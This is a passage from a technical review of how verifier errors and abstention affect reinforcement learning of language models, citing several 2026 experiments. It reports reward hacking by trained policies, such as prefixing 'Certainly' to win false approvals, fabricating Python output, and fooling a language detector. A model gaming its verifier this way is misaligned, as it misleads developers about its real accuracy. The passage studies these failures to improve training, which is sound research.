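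DeepSeek had caught a real error, but exclusion discarded that evidence along with GPT-4o mini's mistake. A policy that learned to satisfy only the lenient judge would face no penalty for the responses on which the judges disagreed. Using the lower of the two ratings, as in the minimum rule for ensembles, would keep the penalty, but it would also penalize any correct responses that the stricter judge wrongly rejected.

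## False approvals against false rejections over a training run

If a withheld verdict earns the same reward as a rejection, abstention prevents some false approvals but also denies reward to some correct arguments that the verifier would have approved. Whether this trade helps depends on how the policy responds to both kinds of error over a whole training run.

Youden's index, J, is one way to measure the trade-off between false approvals and false rejections. It is the share of correct arguments the verifier approves minus the share of wrong ones it approves. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that approves at random, and negative for one that approves a larger share of wrong arguments than of correct ones.

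Suppose a verifier must always decide, and it approves 90% of correct arguments and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows two ways abstention might change these rates.

| | Correct arguments approved | Wrong arguments approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Abstention mostly on wrong arguments | 72% | 6% | 0.66 |
| Abstention mostly on correct arguments | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |

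Abstention raises J if it removes approval from a larger share of wrong arguments than of correct ones. In the second row, 24% of wrong arguments and 18% of correct ones lose approval. In the third row, the figures are 10% and 40%.

Strict thresholds can lower J. J is highest when the verifier approves every argument that is more likely to be correct than the policy's average argument. If the policy is right half the time, the best threshold for J is 0.5, far below the 0.95 that Chow's rule gives when a false approval is 20 times as bad as a withheld verdict. A verifier using the stricter threshold might approve 45% of correct arguments and 1% of wrong ones. Its precision, the share of its approvals that are right, would then be about 98%, but its J would be only 0.44. Gupta and Joshi list whether a developer should maximise J or precision as an open disagreement.

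### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how a policy's responses to one problem change under GRPO. A share p of the responses is wrong, and the verifier approves a correct response with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The average reward is q = a(1 − p) + bp, and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ, so the average advantage is (a − q)/σ for correct responses and (b − q)/σ for wrong ones. The gap between them is J/σ, where J = a − b.

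The share of wrong responses then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, even if the verifier makes many mistakes. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1.

In this model, lowering J slows training but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J stays positive. If training includes a KL penalty, the policy instead settles short of perfect accuracy, at a point that depends on J.

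The speed of learning also depends on σ, which changes with the policy's accuracy. The next table applies the formula to the three verifiers above. The policy learns faster when the gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is larger.

| Policy's accuracy on the problem | No abstention (J = 0.60) | Abstention mostly on wrong arguments (J = 0.66) | Abstention mostly on correct arguments (J = 0.30) |
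|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.99 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.39 | 0.60 |

The abstention that raises J helps most on hard problems, where three-quarters of approvals would otherwise go to wrong responses. On problems the policy already solves 90% of the time, the same abstention slows learning, even though J is higher.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly reversed the test verdicts at set rates and ran each setting five times. Accuracy on new problems was about 12.8% before training.

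| Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training stopped helping at about J = 0 and did great damage just below it, as the model predicts. But every run with verifier errors was still behind the error-free run when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that more training would close the gap.

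Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated a good deal of one kind of random error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, they either left the test results for all 16 rollouts unchanged or, with a set probability, reversed them all. The average score late in training was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

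Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which here equals J, so it keeps the correct sign when e is below one half.

At the same J, errors on individual rollouts did more harm than errors on whole groups. The best score was 0.864 when verdicts were reversed for 10% of individual rollouts, 0.891 when they were reversed for 10% of whole groups, and 0.900 with no errors. Errors on individual rollouts can change which rollouts in a group look better than others.

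Real verifier errors cluster within groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) checked 24,998 groups of eight solutions to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors in a group. By the formula used earlier for ensembles, eight such verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem, and Xin did not train a policy.

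J does not fully predict whether training will succeed, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### Errors that a policy can learn

A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's systematic errors, but it can't learn to trigger random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to add and subtract decimals, introducing one fault at a time into an exact checker. The table shows how often the trained policies were right on a single try and on at least one of 16 tries.

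| Fault in the checker | Qwen, 1 try | Qwen, 16 tries | OLMo, 1 try | OLMo, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this mark | 85.1% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
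| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Approves any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Approves any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the policy could switch to a format the checker accepted, but systematic false approvals did lasting damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered false approvals, the policy put it in front of mostly sound working and then had little reason to improve. When "python" triggered them, the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the output.

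J does not predict these outcomes. The checker with the "python" fault still approved every correct answer, so its J could not be negative. Under Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy should therefore never have fallen, but Qwen's fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. In another test, one checker approved near misses on only one side of the right answer, and another approved them on both sides. The one-sided checker made fewer false approvals at the start, so its J was higher, but the policies trained with it were worse.

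Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger for false approval. Phrases that were common before training led to collapse if the responses containing them were worse than average, and to a plateau if those responses were better than average. Rare phrases from worse responses tended to disappear.

An abstaining verifier may not need to catch every use of an exploit. When the verifier approved wrong answers containing the word "python" only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Using an exact checker every tenth step also largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one every second step.

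### False approvals in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues chose their faults deliberately, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors of a test suite that developers already use. The suite has about three tests per Python problem, and an extended version adds about 105 more to each. Zhang trained one set of policies on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with five runs of 400 steps each.

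The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but on held-out problems the two sets of policies differed by only 0.2 points, and the true gap was very unlikely to exceed 0.75. Yet of 2,821 approved programs that failed the extra tests, 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests themselves.

The policies did not learn to produce more of these programs, even in runs of 800 steps with two other model families. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. Removing false approvals of this kind brings little benefit, so a verifier that abstained on many correct programs to avoid them could easily do more harm than good. But all the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find more to exploit.

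Developers can find out in advance which problems are likely to produce false approvals. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and marked the problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed extra ones. On the marked problems, 46% of the programs approved during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. A verifier could abstain only on the marked problems.

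### Abstaining on unfamiliar methods

A verifier that doesn't recognise a method will tend to withhold its verdict whenever the policy uses that method. If the policy's argument is correct, this is a false rejection. Such rejections are systematic, so experiments with random errors don't establish how much they harm training.

The earlier example with a J of 0.66 can hide such a problem. Suppose that 80% of correct arguments use familiar methods and the verifier approves 87.5% of them, while it approves only 10% of the unfamiliar ones. It still approves 72% of correct arguments overall. If the policy is right half the time, the average advantages are

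- +0.99 for correct arguments that use a familiar method
- −0.59 for correct arguments that use an unfamiliar method
- −0.68 for wrong arguments.

Training discourages the unfamiliar method almost as strongly as it discourages mistakes. As the policy stops using the method, the verifier's approval rate on correct arguments rises towards 87.5% and J rises to about 0.82, so the verifier appears to improve even though the policy is losing a method that works.

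For a problem with no familiar solution, J falls to 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, and learning is very slow. If the verifier withheld its verdict on every unfamiliar argument, J would be −0.06, and training would favour the wrong arguments that the verifier approves.

This probably happens most on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

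The closest experiments are those in which Egashira and colleagues made the checker systematically reject some correct answers. In one, it rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that got its answers past the language detector. Both models then improved, though after a longer delay than with the formatting faults. A policy can evidently work around a very broad refusal if it has another acceptable way to give the same answer.

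That is always possible for sums, but not for a problem with only one workable method. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the policy can't learn anything useful there. Even in their arithmetic tests, false rejections did not always just delay learning, since one formatting fault left OLMo 9 points below the error-free run after 500 steps.

With the formatting faults, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries fell by 1 to 2 points for Qwen and 1 to 6 for OLMo. This is only limited evidence about lost variety, because the measure counts correct answers rather than different methods, and a policy could lose most of its methods without any change in the score.

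Training tends to reduce the variety of methods a policy uses, even with a perfect verifier. In Rad and colleagues' model, whichever correct method is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct responses improves accuracy on a single try but lowers the chance of success over many tries, often because it suppresses other valid solutions. Abstaining on unfamiliar methods would also reduce variety, and it would prevent the policy from building on a new method it had found by chance.

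### Are false approvals worse?

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes false approvals as more directly connected to reward hacking than false rejections. A policy gains by repeating wrong answers that the verifier approves and by avoiding correct answers that it rejects. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, the checker was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50.

False approvals can also leave a policy with no more reward to gain. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics earned reward only for the format of its answers. It used the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only about a third as much as with an exact checker.

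*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that policies exploited verifiers that erred towards approval, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. It recommends the second kind when developers have to choose between them. The study trained a single 4-billion-parameter model on a narrow family of rule-based tasks, and several of its results come from one run.

The evidence is weaker for errors that a policy can't exploit. Gupta and Joshi say that false approvals do more harm than false rejections at the same J, but they rely on a comparison by Rad and colleagues that found a difference of 1.4 points, in one model on one task. By the same paper's formula, false rejections do less harm while the policy is mostly wrong and more harm once it is mostly right, and the policy in that comparison was never right more than 21% of the time.

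Egashira and colleagues got mixed results with random errors at a J of 0.5. OLMo did 7 points worse with false rejections than with false approvals, while Qwen did 2 points better. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but with their method of adding errors, swapping the rates has almost no effect on the advantages. They say this method can't show which kind of error is worse.

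False rejections by real checkers also harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's natural false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to other models.

Egashira and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a broad refusal to block an exploit. The checker gave no reward to responses in English and approved any other response containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the word and learned the task after a delay. OLMo collapsed completely, possibly because it had again learned to fool the language detector.
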